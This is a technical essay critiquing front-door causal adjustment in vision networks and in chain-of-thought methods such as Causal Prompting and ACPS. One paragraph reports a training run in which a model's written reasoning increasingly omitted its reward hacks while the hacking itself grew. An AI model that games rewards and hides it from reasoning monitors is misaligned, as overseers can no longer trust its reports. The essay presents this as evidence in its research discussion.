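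Systems from 2026 still use the same basic design. *Bridge* (2026), which aims to make image recognition work in new domains, reduces front-door adjustment to estimating the average mediator and the average input. *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention* (2026) does the same to assess personality. It builds its dictionaries with K-means and applies front-door adjustment to features already processed by a back-door module.

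### Back-door designs need a list of confounders

Back-door adjustment needs no mediator, but the designer has to decide what the confounders are and how to represent them. For navigation, Wang and colleagues list 74 classes of keywords and 50 types of room. For first-person video, Liu, Song and colleagues list every verb-noun pair in the training descriptions. The main argument for the front-door approach is that back-door adjustment does not correct for biases missing from the list, such as an unusual style of decoration.

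Yang, Zhang and Cai compared back-door and front-door adjustment in captioning. A back-door version with a list of 80 object categories scored 126.9, and the front-door version scored 127.6. They conclude that front-door adjustment is better when the confounder is unobserved. But the front-door version also used the ConceptNet facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adjustment.

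The back-door module for first-person video averages the features of all the verb-noun pairs, weighted by their frequency, and adds the resulting vector to the features of every description. Because the vector is always the same, the next layer could probably have learned this shift without the module. Yet the module alone raised the overlap score from 59.9% to 61.2%, so a gain of about one point on this benchmark may have nothing to do with removing confounding.

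Some designs intervene more directly, by changing the input images. Ouyang and Zhu (2026), in *CVGL*, match street photographs with aerial images of the same place. They assume that the coarsest and finest patterns in a photograph mostly reflect lighting and style, while the patterns in between show roads and buildings. During training, they randomly distort the coarsest and finest patterns and encourage the network to produce similar features for the original and distorted photographs. On images with artificial corruptions such as bad weather, the network ranked the correct aerial image first 88.11% of the time, up from 85.94%. This approach avoids relying on an approximate average over confounders, but it requires the designers to be right about which patterns are irrelevant.

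*ViD* (2026) addresses gender bias in large vision-language models by masking some of the attention between image and text inside the network. The masking is intended to stop learned language patterns from influencing the model's internal representation of the input. The outcome in the paper's causal diagram is the text the model generates, so the method concerns effects on the model's output, not on a real-world label.

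## Using a language model's written reasoning as the mediator

The mediators in vision systems are lists of numbers inside a network. A language model often writes out its reasoning before answering, which gives researchers a mediator they can read. *Causal Prompting* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies front-door adjustment to this written reasoning, or chain of thought. X is the prompt, M is the reasoning, Y is the answer, and U is the set of biases from the training data, which may link certain phrases to certain answers.

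The method does not require a list of biases. It also does not require access to the model's weights or output probabilities, so it works on models that people can use only through a company's interface.

### The procedure

The prompt contains a question and a few demonstrations, which are solved examples for the model to imitate. With the default settings, the procedure is:

1. Sample 40 chains of thought from the same prompt.
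2. Convert each chain into a vector using BERT, a smaller language model, and group the vectors into eight clusters. The chain nearest the centre of each cluster represents it.
3. Estimate P(m | x) for each representative as its cluster's share of the 40 chains.
4. For each representative, search a training set for examples whose wrong reasoning resembles it. Show the model these mistakes with their corrections, and ask it to improve the representative chain in the same way.
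5. Repeat step 4's request ten times. The share of runs that give the answer y is the estimate of P(y | do(m)).
6. Multiply these shares by the cluster weights, add them up, and choose the answer with the highest total.

Steps 4 and 5 replace the inner sum of the front-door formula, Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′). Zhang and colleagues justify this with the geometric-mean shortcut from the vision systems, which replaces many values of x′ with their average. A prompt can't hold an average of the whole training set, so they use only the most relevant examples. But the formula weights each x′ by how common it is rather than by its resemblance to m. Only the demonstrations vary, because changing the question would change the problem.

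### What changes the vote in one example

In one question, a merchant can buy $5,000 of jewellery, which should rise by 2.5%, or $8,000 of gadgets, which should rise by 1.2%. The largest profit is $125, from the jewellery. Of 40 sampled reasoning chains, 19 answered $96 and 18 answered $125. Self-consistency, a standard method that takes the most common answer across sampled chains, therefore gave the wrong answer. Causal Prompting gave $125 a weight of 75.5% and $96 a weight of 17.25%.

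The improvement came from the clustering. Six of the eight representatives had already reached $125, and their clusters contained 82.5% of the chains. The correction step then lowered the weight on $125 to 75.5% and fixed neither of the two wrong representatives. If both methods used the same 40 chains, at least 15 of the 33 chains in the six $125 clusters gave a different answer. Counting every chain under its representative's answer helped here, but it could also turn a correct majority into a wrong one.

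### Results on seven datasets

Zhang and colleagues tested LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters), LLaMA 3 (8 billion) and GPT-3.5. The datasets cover mathematics (GSM8K and the algebra part of MATH), questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA and MuSiQue), and three language tasks: identifying the sentiment about one feature of a product, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and checking a claim against evidence. The baselines were demonstrations without reasoning, demonstrations with reasoning, and self-consistency with 40 samples.

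Causal Prompting beat every baseline on every dataset with all three models. The table compares it with self-consistency, the strongest baseline. HotpotQA and MuSiQue scores are the percentage of answers that match the reference exactly. The last three rows combine ordinary and adversarial examples.

| Dataset | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 31.9% → 36.5% | 82.4% → 88.0% | 80.2% → 85.4% |
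| MATH (algebra) | 6.3% → 8.8% | 56.6% → 62.8% | 58.4% → 70.2% |
| HotpotQA | 49.3% → 52.2% | 52.7% → 58.5% | 41.6% → 58.2% |
| MuSiQue | 31.2% → 34.7% | 41.4% → 48.1% | 46.3% → 50.1% |
| Sentiment | 53.7% → 67.6% | 75.9% → 79.1% | 74.6% → 80.1% |
| Sentence inference | 33.6% → 50.8% | 65.2% → 68.0% | 66.9% → 71.9% |
| Claim checking | 72.2% → 81.1% | 83.9% → 86.7% | 82.7% → 86.5% |

These scores are probably somewhat too high because the researchers report results for the best threshold on each dataset. The method adjusts an answer only when the most common answer's share of the self-consistency vote is below that threshold. With LLaMA 3, adjusting every answer substantially lowered accuracy on the three language tasks. The wrong and corrected reasoning in the demonstrations usually end in opposite labels, which can lead the model to reverse an answer that was already right.

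The adversarial examples are more relevant to spurious correlations. For sentiment, they include reviews that reverse the opinion about the target feature or express the opposite opinion about other features. For sentence inference, they add irrelevant sentences or change numbers and keywords. For claim checking, they pair each claim and its evidence with a contrary claim and matching evidence, so the wording of the claim alone gives no clue to the answer.

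Causal Prompting had the highest accuracy on the adversarial examples in all nine combinations of task and model. The next table shows how many points accuracy fell from the ordinary to the adversarial examples, first for self-consistency and then for Causal Prompting.

| Task | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 32.6 → 8.3 | 7.0 → 1.1 | 8.1 → 3.3 |
| Sentence inference | 6.9 → 8.8 | 19.0 → 18.1 | 20.8 → 18.3 |
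| Claim checking | 8.4 → 11.9 | 14.3 → 13.1 | 12.4 → 12.1 |

The gap shrank a lot only on the sentiment task. On the other two tasks, Causal Prompting improved accuracy on both kinds of example by similar amounts, which looks more like a general gain than less reliance on misleading clues.

### The conditional front-door formula

*Debiasing Large Language Models via Adaptive Causal Prompting with Sketch-of-Thought* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents ACPS, a later method that shortens the reasoning by replacing full sentences with equations or keywords joined by arrows. ACPS also chooses between two versions of the front-door formula. For questions that come with background passages, it uses the conditional front-door criterion, which still requires full mediation but relaxes the other two conditions. A set of measured variables C may block the back-door paths from X to M, and X and C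 together must block those from M to Y.

The formula is the one used earlier for studies with covariates:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_m P(m | x, c) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′, c) P(x′ | c)

The conditional version is needed when a measured variable affects both the treatment and the mediator. In the smoking example, smokers may be more likely to live in cities, where pollution adds tar to their lungs. Suppose half the population lives in cities, including 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers. In cities, 95% of smokers and 45% of non-smokers have tar, compared with 55% and 5% in the countryside. Smoking raises the chance of tar by 50 percentage points in both places, but the overall difference between smokers and non-smokers is 87% − 13% = 74 points. The standard formula would use this 74-point difference instead of the 50-point effect that the conditional version recovers.

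In ACPS, C is the background passages. A passage about a family of retailers, for example, influences both the question someone writes about it and the model's reasoning. Li and colleagues choose the formula with an existing classifier, which sorts questions by the style of shorthand that suits them and doesn't test whether the causal conditions hold. They use the standard formula for arithmetic and the conditional one for questions that link several facts. For common-sense questions and fact checking, the choice depends on whether there are background passages.

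The choice of formula also makes little difference to the calculation. The passages for a given question are fixed, so P(c) multiplies every answer's total by the same number and cannot change the winner. Li and colleagues then treat the prompt as a constant and drop the sum over x′. What remains is

Σ_c P(c) Σ_m P(m | x, c) P(y | m, x, c) = Σ_c P(c) P(y | x, c)

This is back-door adjustment for the passages alone. It doesn't remove confounding by U, which was the reason for using a front-door method.

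ACPS samples nine sketches, each at a different temperature (a setting that controls how random the output is), and groups them into four clusters. It then generates three answers per cluster and takes a weighted vote. Because the temperatures differ, the cluster sizes don't estimate P(m | x) for any single temperature.

### How well ACPS works

Li and colleagues tested ACPS on seven datasets: the same two mathematics and two multi-fact datasets, two sets of common-sense questions, and the adversarial version of claim checking. They used Ministral (3 billion parameters), LLaMA 3.1 (8 billion) and GPT-3.5, and compared ACPS with baselines that included self-consistency, Causal Prompting and ordinary sketches. With GPT-3.5, ACPS scored higher than Causal Prompting on four datasets (61.3% to 57.1% on HotpotQA, for example) and slightly lower on the other three. Its reasoning usually took fewer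 than three steps, compared with more than six for some full-sentence methods on HotpotQA.

Some of the baselines look too weak. On GSM8K with LLaMA 3.1, ACPS scored 79.7% and self-consistency scored 30.8%, which is lower than the 38.1% for a single chain of thought. Zhang and colleagues got 82.4% from self-consistency using LLaMA 3, an earlier model of the same size. On adversarial claim checking with GPT-3.5, self-consistency scored 54.6% in the ACPS paper but 78.6% in Zhang and colleagues' earlier paper. Differences in prompts or answer extraction may explain these gaps.

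The MuSiQue results for GPT-3.5 also contain an error. The reported scores for ACPS are 77.0% for exact match and 67.2% for F1. F1 gives full credit for exact matches and partial credit for overlapping words, so it can't be lower than the exact-match score.

To test robustness, Li and colleagues altered the evidence in HotpotQA. Replacing one piece of evidence with unrelated text lowered ACPS from 61.3% to 37.7% and Causal Prompting from 57.1% to 34.6%. Shuffling the evidence instead lowered them to 60.2% and 51.3%. But shuffling raised the score of a single chain of thought from 40.5% to 52.8%. It is hard to see why shuffling would help that much, so these comparisons may be very noisy.

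### What is confounded when the user sets the prompt?

Zhang and colleagues say they ignore the link from U to the reasoning so that their diagram meets the front-door criterion. They justify this by observing that models often reason correctly at first and go wrong in the last step. In the merchant example, however, the wrong chains reach $96 because they compare the final values of the goods instead of the profits. If a bias caused that mistake, it affected the reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that such links may exist, but hope that sampling varied chains keeps any one biased chain from dominating. This wouldn't help if the same bias affected most of the chains.

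Whether these links matter depends on which of the two causal questions about a model we ask. If Y is the model's answer, there is nothing to adjust for, because the user setting the prompt is already an intervention and the model's weights are the same for every prompt. Any bias in the weights is part of how the prompt affects the answer. So self-consistency already estimates P(y | do(x)) by running the prompt many times.

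This lets us check the front-door estimate. In the merchant example, 47.5% of the direct samples answered $96, with a standard error of about 8 points. A valid front-door estimate should be close to that, but Causal Prompting's was 17.25%. The difference comes from replacing clusters with representatives and from running new prompts. It can't come from removing confounding, because there was none. Causal Prompting's result is therefore a worse estimate of how the original prompt affects the model, though it may be a better answer to the merchant's question.

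If Y is instead the correct answer, the diagram also fails, because there is no arrow from the reasoning to Y. The correct profit is $125 whatever the model writes.

Confounding could arise in records of conversations that the researcher did not control. Suppose a chatbot remembers a user's profession from earlier chats. The profession could affect both how the user phrases a question and, through this memory, how the chatbot answers, so it might be an unobserved confounder. Anyone who could run the chatbot could avoid this problem by assigning prompts at random.

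### Does the reasoning carry the whole effect of the prompt?

Full mediation requires the prompt to affect the answer only through the written reasoning. An ordinary language model doesn't satisfy this, because it has access to both the prompt and the reasoning when it produces the answer. Causal Prompting also repeats the original question when it asks the model to improve a chain of thought. A designer could enforce full mediation by giving only the reasoning to a fresh copy of the model, but the reasoning would then have to contain everything needed to answer. Short sketches make this harder because they leave out detail.

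The direct effect might still be small. One could measure it by holding the reasoning fixed, changing part of the prompt, and checking whether the answer changes, but neither paper reports this test. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that answers can follow from implicit reasoning instead of the written chain. They use that work to motivate the confounder, but it is also evidence against full mediation.

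Google measured how often a model's written reasoning failed to mention its reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task) during a training run that acted directly on that reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible during training, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

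This was a small run, not part of any production model, and the model still mentioned most hacks at the end of the run. But it shows that training can make a model's reasoning a less complete record of what the model does.

Written reasoning can fully mediate a hint's effect on the answer even if it never mentions the hint. If a user hints that the answer is C, the model might write a one-sided argument for C without mentioning the hint, and the hint's influence would still pass through the text. Full mediation fails only if the hint changes the answer when the text is held fixed.

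*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that prompts can bias a model's answers even when the model writes no reasoning. The researchers compared pairs of prompts that were identical except for a misleading cue, such as a user's remark that C is probably right, and asked for a single-letter answer. The cues often changed correct answers to wrong ones in five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Since the models wrote no reasoning, the experiment doesn't measure how much of a prompt's influence on the answer bypasses the reasoning when a model does write it.

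The same experiments are evidence against the idea that U consists of biases from pre-training. In four of the five model families, the version without alignment tuning (later training that makes a model follow instructions and behave as intended) changed its answer on less than 4% as many pairs as the tuned version did. In the fifth, Qwen 2.5, the untuned version changed its answer more often. So the susceptibility seems to come largely from alignment tuning. Gupta and colleagues also corrected 7–20% of the cue-induced errors by adjusting the models' internal activations, while random adjustments of the same size corrected less than 5%.

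Newer designs may do more of their reasoning outside the text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which would let it work outside the usual sequential reasoning. The prompt can affect the answer through any reasoning that never appears in the text.

### Structured sampling without the causal interpretation

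Causal Prompting could still be a good way to sample and combine answers. It makes 120 requests per question, compared with 40 for self-consistency, but the extra requests don't seem to explain all of its gain in accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues gave self-consistency up to 100 samples, its accuracy levelled off, and Causal Prompting was more accurate with the same amount of compute.

They also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using LLaMA 3:

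| Version | GSM8K | MATH (algebra) | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-consistency | 82.4% | 56.6% | 52.7% | 41.4% |
| Eight random chains instead of clusters | 84.5% | 56.7% | 56.4% | 47.1% |
| Random demonstrations of corrections | 86.1% | 53.0% | 56.9% | 47.4% |
| Simple majority vote over the final answers | 81.4% | 45.1% | 55.1% | 41.3% |
| Full method | 88.0% | 62.8% | 58.5% | 48.1% |

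Of these, random demonstrations are the closest to the front-door formula, because random draws from the training set follow P(x′). But demonstrations chosen for similarity did better on all four datasets. This suggests that they help by showing the model how to correct relevant mistakes, not by approximating an average over prompts.

Removing the weights reduced performance the most. Without them, a simple majority vote over the final answers gives a cluster of one chain as much influence as a cluster of fifteen. The weights give common lines of reasoning more influence, as self-consistency already does by counting every chain.

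The version with eight random chains keeps the correction step but drops the clusters and their weights. It achieved most of the full method's gain over self-consistency on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, about a third on GSM8K and almost none on MATH. A fairer baseline would apply the same correction step to all 40 chains and then take a majority vote. This would show whether clustering adds anything beyond a second attempt with relevant examples.

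## Checking whether a network's adjustment identifies a causal effect

A paper that claims front-door deconfounding usually shows the front-door diagram, quotes the formula and presents a network with a similar structure. The network's output is a causal effect only if the mediator, the confounder and the data meet the formula's conditions. A reader can check most of these conditions from the paper's diagram and equations.

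There is little published criticism of these systems. Unless a source is named, the arguments below are new applications of standard theory, not established criticisms.

### Did the mediator help produce the labels?

A mediator has to lie on a path by which X influenced Y. For a labelled photograph, that path ran from the image (X) through an annotator's perception and judgement to the recorded label (Y). A feature that a network computes from the stored image after the label was recorded can't have influenced the annotator's label. In the causal diagram, the feature has an arrow coming in from X but none going out to Y. It therefore intercepts no path from image to label, and full mediation fails however well the feature predicts the label.

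Many papers overlook the requirement that the mediator affect the labels, because a network's layers look like a causal chain. *Concept-wise Fine-tuning Matters in Preventing Negative Transfer* (2023), for example, describes front-door adjustment as "introducing a mediator" between a network's features and the label. Adding a layer to a network does not add a mediator to the labelling process, which has already finished. A simple test is whether changing the mediator before annotation began would have changed the labels.

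Some datasets contain a real mediator. For example, if a radiologist writes a report on each scan and someone else later assigns labels by reading only the reports, the scan affects the label only through the report. A record of what each annotator noticed in a photograph might also be a mediator.

A feature computed from the photograph can only partly stand in for what the annotator noticed. The front-door formula relies on cases where M differs although X is the same, such as smokers with and without tar. Here, those cases are annotators who notice different things in the same photograph. A computed feature always has the same value for the same photograph, so it leaves out this variation.

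Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) make the closest published objection in *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition*. One of them also co-wrote the Causal Attention paper. They write that front-door adjustment assumes a mediator that is visible from the combination of image and language. They call this requirement "inapplicable" in general visual recognition and use back-door adjustment instead. Their objection is narrower than the one above because they accept that the mediator is visible in vision-language tasks.

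A layer can be a genuine mediator if the outcome is the network's own output. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) uses a diagram in which the input affects a set of features, the features determine a set of concepts, and the concepts determine the output. By design, the network has no other route from input to output. The paper also states a positivity condition, and a separate model supplies alternative concept values during training. This is a sound way to study what a network does, but it doesn't estimate the effect of an image on a human label.

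### Can the mediator vary when the input stays the same?

The 2021 image classifier by Li, Zhang and colleagues lets other images influence the prediction through a training step. It sets P(m | x) = 1 for the feature that the network computes. The following example shows why this is a problem even if we ignore the first check and assume that M affects Y.

Let X be a fair coin and let M always equal X. Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when X = 1 and with probability 0.2 when X = 0. Two models fit both these data and the front-door diagram:

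- **No confounding.** Y depends only on M, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8.
- **Only confounding.** U is a fair coin and X copies it. Y depends only on U, and is 1 with probability 0.8 when U = 1 and 0.2 when U = 0. Setting X to 1 doesn't change U, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5.

In both models, X, M and Y are all 1 in 40% of cases and all 0 in another 40%. In 10% of cases, X and M are 1 and Y is 0, and in the remaining 10%, X and M are 0 and Y is 1. Because these frequencies are the same in both models, we can't tell the models apart by observing X, M and Y, however much data we collect.

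The front-door formula fails because one of its terms is undefined:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × P(Y = 1 | M = 1, X = 0)

M is never 1 when X is 0, so the last probability could be anything from 0 to 1. The effect of setting X to 1 is therefore only known to lie between 0.4 and 0.9.

A trained network still returns a number for the missing combination. If it has learned to rely on M, it will predict 0.8 there, and the formula will give 0.8. If it has learned to rely on X, it will predict 0.2, and the formula will give 0.5. A logistic regression trained by gradient descent from zero weights will give two identical inputs equal weights, so it will predict 0.5 and the formula will give 0.65. All three models make the same, correct predictions on the training data, so the supposed causal effect depends on how the model extrapolates to the missing combination.

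The problem is usually worse with real images. If each of 10,000 training images has a different feature value, the inner sum for one image has 10,000 terms, and the training set contains data for only the term that pairs that image with its own feature.

Li and colleagues give a proof in an appendix that their feature meets the front-door criterion. They treat the network's own layers as the causal path from image to label, which is the error described in the first check. For positivity, they consider only the feature value that the network computes from the image itself, which has probability 1 given that image. This is enough for the outer sum, but the inner sum combines that value with every other image x′, and most of those combinations have probability zero.

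A general theorem from *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) gives the same result without the coin. It applies to diagrams in which some variables are fully determined by their parents. Removing such a variable and connecting its parents directly to its children often doesn't change whether an effect is identifiable. This holds for a measured variable that is neither the treatment nor the outcome, if its parents are also measured and the positivity assumptions don't involve it. Removing a deterministic M from the front-door diagram leaves X → Y and the unobserved common cause of X and Y. This is the bow pattern, so the effect is unidentifiable.

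A paper also cannot avoid this problem by assuming strict positivity and citing Pearl's theorem. Chen and Darwiche point out that if positivity and determinism contradict each other, no distribution satisfies both, and every effect is then trivially identifiable. A proof from such contradictory assumptions would be valid but would not apply to any actual network.

Work on the do-calculus also shows that identification can fail without positivity. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) explains that some derivations cancel the same probability from both sides of an equation, which is allowed only if that probability isn't zero. *Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (2022) gives a diagram with two treatments for which do-calculus methods classify an effect as identifiable. But if both treatments always copy the same hidden variable, two models can produce the same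 distribution of observed data and different values for the effect. Papers on front-door estimation therefore tend to state the positivity condition. *Debiased Front-Door Learners for Heterogeneous Effects* (2025), for instance, requires each value of a binary mediator to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1 for every treatment and almost every set of covariate values.

However, a causal effect can still be identified when some combinations of values have zero probability or density. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (2026) describes continuous variables whose density is zero over a large region, yet Rule 2 of the do-calculus still holds almost everywhere. The data must therefore define each term the formula uses, even if some combinations of values never occur.

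Causal Attention also has the same problem, even though it interprets attention weights as probabilities and so spreads P(m | x) over several image regions. The regions all come from the current image, and a region cut from one photograph has probability zero in another, so the inner sum again pairs regions with images in which they never occur. The network also computes a weighted average of the regions, which is a fixed function of the input, instead of selecting one at random.

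The same problem arises in Mao and colleagues' diagram, between the spurious factors W and the causal factors Z. W determines Z, and Z determines the label. They argue that Z shares no hidden causes with the label because Z is "a direct function of W". If that function is deterministic, though, Z can't vary while W stays the same. Suppose W consists of all the small patches in a photograph of a duck. The bird in that photograph can't have the shape of a woodpecker, so the data don't define P(y | z, w′) for the shape of a woodpecker and the patches of a duck. Under their assumption of selective prediction, the network outputs the right probability for such pairs, so they are assuming the part of the answer that the data can't provide. Their argument would work if Z also depended on random factors unrelated to the label.

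One way to handle positivity violations is to drop subgroups with poor overlap. Pitts and colleagues note that this would exclude every observation in their study of surgery and anaesthesia, so they relied on extra assumptions instead. A paper on image classification could likewise state and defend its assumptions about pairs of m and x′ that never occur.

### Does adding noise to the mediator help?

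A defender might reply that the mediator can be random. Mao and colleagues sample their representation at random, and a designer could add noise to any computed feature. Positivity holds if the noise can produce every value of M from every image.

But the network generates this noise after the annotators have finished, so it can't have influenced the labels. Once x′ is known, the noisy feature gives no further information about the label, and P(y | m, x′) = P(y | x′). The front-door formula then becomes

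Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′) P(x′) = P(y)

The formula now gives the overall frequency of each label for every image. In the coin example, it gives 0.5 for both values of X. This is correct if the association is due entirely to the confounder and wrong if there is no confounding. Noise fixes the positivity problem, but the first check still fails, and as a result the formula now gives a definite wrong answer.

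A network that classifies images better than chance must therefore depart from this calculation. Mao and colleagues' method departs from it by giving the second network only patches of x′, so the representation still adds information about the object's shape. This may well be useful, but the causal interpretation then depends on selective prediction and not on the noise.

### Does the confounder reach the mediator?

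The front-door conditions require that X and M have no hidden common cause. The diagram Yang and colleagues use to motivate Causal Attention violates this. Their confounder is the common knowledge that people ride horses. It has one arrow to the image, because it affects which scenes people photograph, and another to the objects in the image, because it determines which kinds of object the detector can recognise. The objects then affect the caption. In a footnote, they replace the path from image to confounder to objects to caption, "for convenience", with a double-headed arrow between image and caption.

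The two diagrams make different assumptions. With the double-headed arrow, the confounder bypasses the mediator, as the front-door criterion requires. In the original diagram, it goes through the objects. If the objects are the mediator M, then X and M have a hidden common cause, and the caption depends only on M. So P(y | m, x′) = P(y | m), the inner sum changes nothing, and the formula reduces to

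Σ_m P(m | x) P(y | m) = P(y | x)

Front-door adjustment then returns the raw association that it was supposed to correct.

Suppose half of all photographs come from riding schools, and horses appear in 80% of these and 20% of the others. An annotator notices riding in 20% of photographs taken elsewhere that have no horse. A horse adds 20 percentage points to this chance, and a riding school adds 40. The caption mentions riding 90% of the time if the annotator noticed it and 10% otherwise, a difference of 80 points. A horse therefore raises the chance that the caption mentions riding by 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, or 16 points. But annotators notice riding in 72% of all photographs with horses and 28% of those without. The raw difference in how often captions mention riding is therefore 0.44 × 0.80 = 0.352, or 35.2 points, and the front-door formula gives the same figure.

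The diagram fails the front-door criterion even if the detected objects are not the mediator. One could argue that they are not, because the paper uses different letters for the objects and the regions that attention selects. But if the path from image to objects to caption bypasses the selected regions, those regions don't fully mediate the effect. If the path runs through the regions, the confounder still reaches the mediator.

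The broader conditions in *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* can't help here. An arrow X → M and a hidden common cause of X and M together form a bow pattern. Because M affects the caption, this pattern forms a hedge for the effect of X on the caption, so no formula based on the image, objects and captions can recover that effect.

A better defence of Causal Attention is that the trained network's parameters are the same for every image, so common knowledge can influence a computed feature only through the image. This removes the arrow from the confounder to the mediator. But the fixed parameters also make the feature a fixed function of the image, so it fails the positivity check. If M were instead what a human annotator noticed, it could vary between annotators and would help produce the labels. But common knowledge about horses probably affects both what people notice and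 what they write. A mediator in this kind of dataset therefore tends to fail at least one check.

### Do the weights on other inputs depend on the current input?

The inner sum has to weight each x′ by P(x′), its share of the population. A quick test is whether two different inputs would produce the same weights. Causal Attention fails this test because it first writes the formula with P(x′) but then replaces P(x′) with a probability that depends on the input in the equation that the network implements. *Causality is all you need* (2023) makes the same substitution from one equation to the next.

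Small changes in these weights can matter a lot. In Pearl's smoking table, half the population smokes, so smokers and non-smokers should each get a weight of 50%. The table below shows what happens if an attention layer gives more weight to the group that matches the intervention, meaning smokers for do(smoke) and non-smokers for do(not smoke).

| Weight on the matching group | Cancer rate, do(smoke) | Cancer rate, do(not smoke) | Estimated effect |
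|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 45.25% | 49.75% | −4.5 points |
| 60% | 53.25% | 41.75% | +11.5 points |
| 100% | 85.25% | 9.75% | +75.5 points |

The estimate changes sign once the matching group's weight reaches about 53%. Attention layers generally give more weight to entries that resemble the query, so an error in this direction is plausible. Its size depends on what the network has learned.

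Some designs pass this check. Li and colleagues sample images from each cluster in proportion to its size, and Mao and colleagues draw from the whole training set when they classify a new image. But correct weights can't make up for a missing mediator or undefined terms.

### Treating the formula as inspiration

Another defence is that the front-door formula can suggest a useful regulariser, meaning a change to training that steers a network towards some solutions over others, even if it doesn't identify a causal effect. Yang and colleagues sometimes describe their method this way, as "mimicking" an intervention by bringing in other samples. The link Li and colleagues draw between their method and MAML also fits this view, since training a network to adapt well can be justified without a causal diagram.

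This is a reasonable defence of the methods. In the coin example, a regulariser that makes the network rely on M gives 0.8, and one that makes it rely on X gives 0.5. The data can't determine which is better, but a designer may know. Learning to predict from M is probably a good idea if M mostly captures a bird's shape and x′ mostly supplies a background. If M also captures the background, the same training might not reduce the spurious correlation at all.

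But with this defence, the paper can no longer cite Pearl's theorem as a reason to expect better results on new data, so it has to show the improvement by experiment. It also can't use the usual argument for choosing front-door over back-door methods.

Wang and colleagues show that back-door methods for images have a positivity problem too. Adjusting for the setting of a photograph requires examples of every class in every setting, but some combinations, such as a fish in the sky, are hard to find. Merging settings until each group contains every class can lead the method to discard valid clues. In one of their examples, all the birds in the group that contains sky have their wings unfolded, so a method that removes whatever distinguishes this group also removes the wings.

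### Networks that decide identifiability first

Neural networks can estimate front-door effects properly if their structure follows a stated causal diagram. In the neural causal models of Xia and colleagues, each measured variable has its own small network, which receives only that variable's parents in the diagram and random noise. Variables with a hidden common cause share a noise input. In the tar example, the networks for smoking and cancer would share a noise input, while the network for tar would receive smoking and separate noise. The tar network has to reproduce the measured tar data.

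The procedure tests whether the effect is identifiable before it reports an estimate:

1. Build two copies of the model from the same diagram.
2. Train both to match the observed data, but push one towards the largest possible value of P(y | do(x)) and the other towards the smallest. The push gets weaker as training goes on.
3. Compute the effect in each copy by replacing the network for X with the constant x.
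4. If the two values agree to within a small threshold, report the effect. Otherwise, report that it is not identifiable.

Xia and colleagues proved that, with perfect training and unlimited data, this procedure agrees with the do-calculus on whether an effect is identifiable. They tested it on eight diagrams with binary variables. For the four identifiable diagrams, including the front-door one, the gap between the two copies gradually shrank towards zero. For the other four, the gap grew quickly and stayed large. The procedure never misclassified the bow pattern.

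They also trained an ordinary generative model without a causal diagram. Its fit to the observed distribution improved with more data, but it gave the wrong effect for three of the four identifiable diagrams. The exception was a diagram in which P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). A good fit to the data therefore did not show that the model had learned the causal effect.

The theorem assumes positivity, but the same search would reveal the problem in the coin example. One copy could fit the data perfectly with an effect of 0.4 and the other with an effect of 0.9, and further training would not make them agree. The designer of a front-door image classifier could run a similar test by training two networks to fit the labels equally well while increasing the difference between their adjusted predictions.

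Kevin Xia and Elias Bareinboim also worked on the paper by Mao and colleagues, which likewise considers identifiability first. Because it lists its assumptions explicitly, readers can criticise specific ones more easily than in most papers on front-door networks.

Neural causal models require a causal diagram as input, so a researcher using one for photographs would still need to find a mediator, a measured variable that carries the image's influence to the label.

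## Measuring whether reliance on spurious correlations has fallen

A front-door network can fail every check in the previous section and still rely less on spurious correlations than an ordinary network. Only experiments can show whether it does. The most common experiment, measuring accuracy on an ordinary test set, is a poor way to find out.

### Why in-distribution gains are weak evidence

Suppose one network classifies birds by shape alone and is right 90% of the time on any background, while another uses only the background. On new images from the same distribution as the pasted-bird training set, the second network has the higher accuracy, 95%, even though it misclassifies every waterbird on land.

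A method that stops a network from using the background should therefore leave in-distribution accuracy unchanged or lower it. If accuracy rises, the more likely causes are extra parameters, better attention or better tuning. Ignoring a misleading feature can help slightly when training data are scarce, because the network has less to overfit, but a higher score doesn't show that this happened. Causal Attention's gains in captioning and question answering could have come from those other causes.

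Models with similar average accuracy can also differ greatly in accuracy on their worst group. Sagawa and colleagues trained the same network on waterbirds, once with ordinary training and once with group DRO, and stopped both early. Average accuracy was 93.8% with ordinary training and 93.2% with group DRO, but worst-group accuracy was 6.7% and 86.0%, respectively.

### Better measures, computed for one classifier

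The Waterbirds training set has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. The table gives each group's approximate share of the training set and the accuracy of a hypothetical classifier.

| Group | Share of training images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 99% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 85% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 96% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 60% |

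Weighting the groups by their shares gives an in-distribution accuracy of 97.4%. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations, describes three alternatives:

- **Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest of the four figures, 60%.
- **Average group accuracy** gives every group the same weight, which makes 85%.
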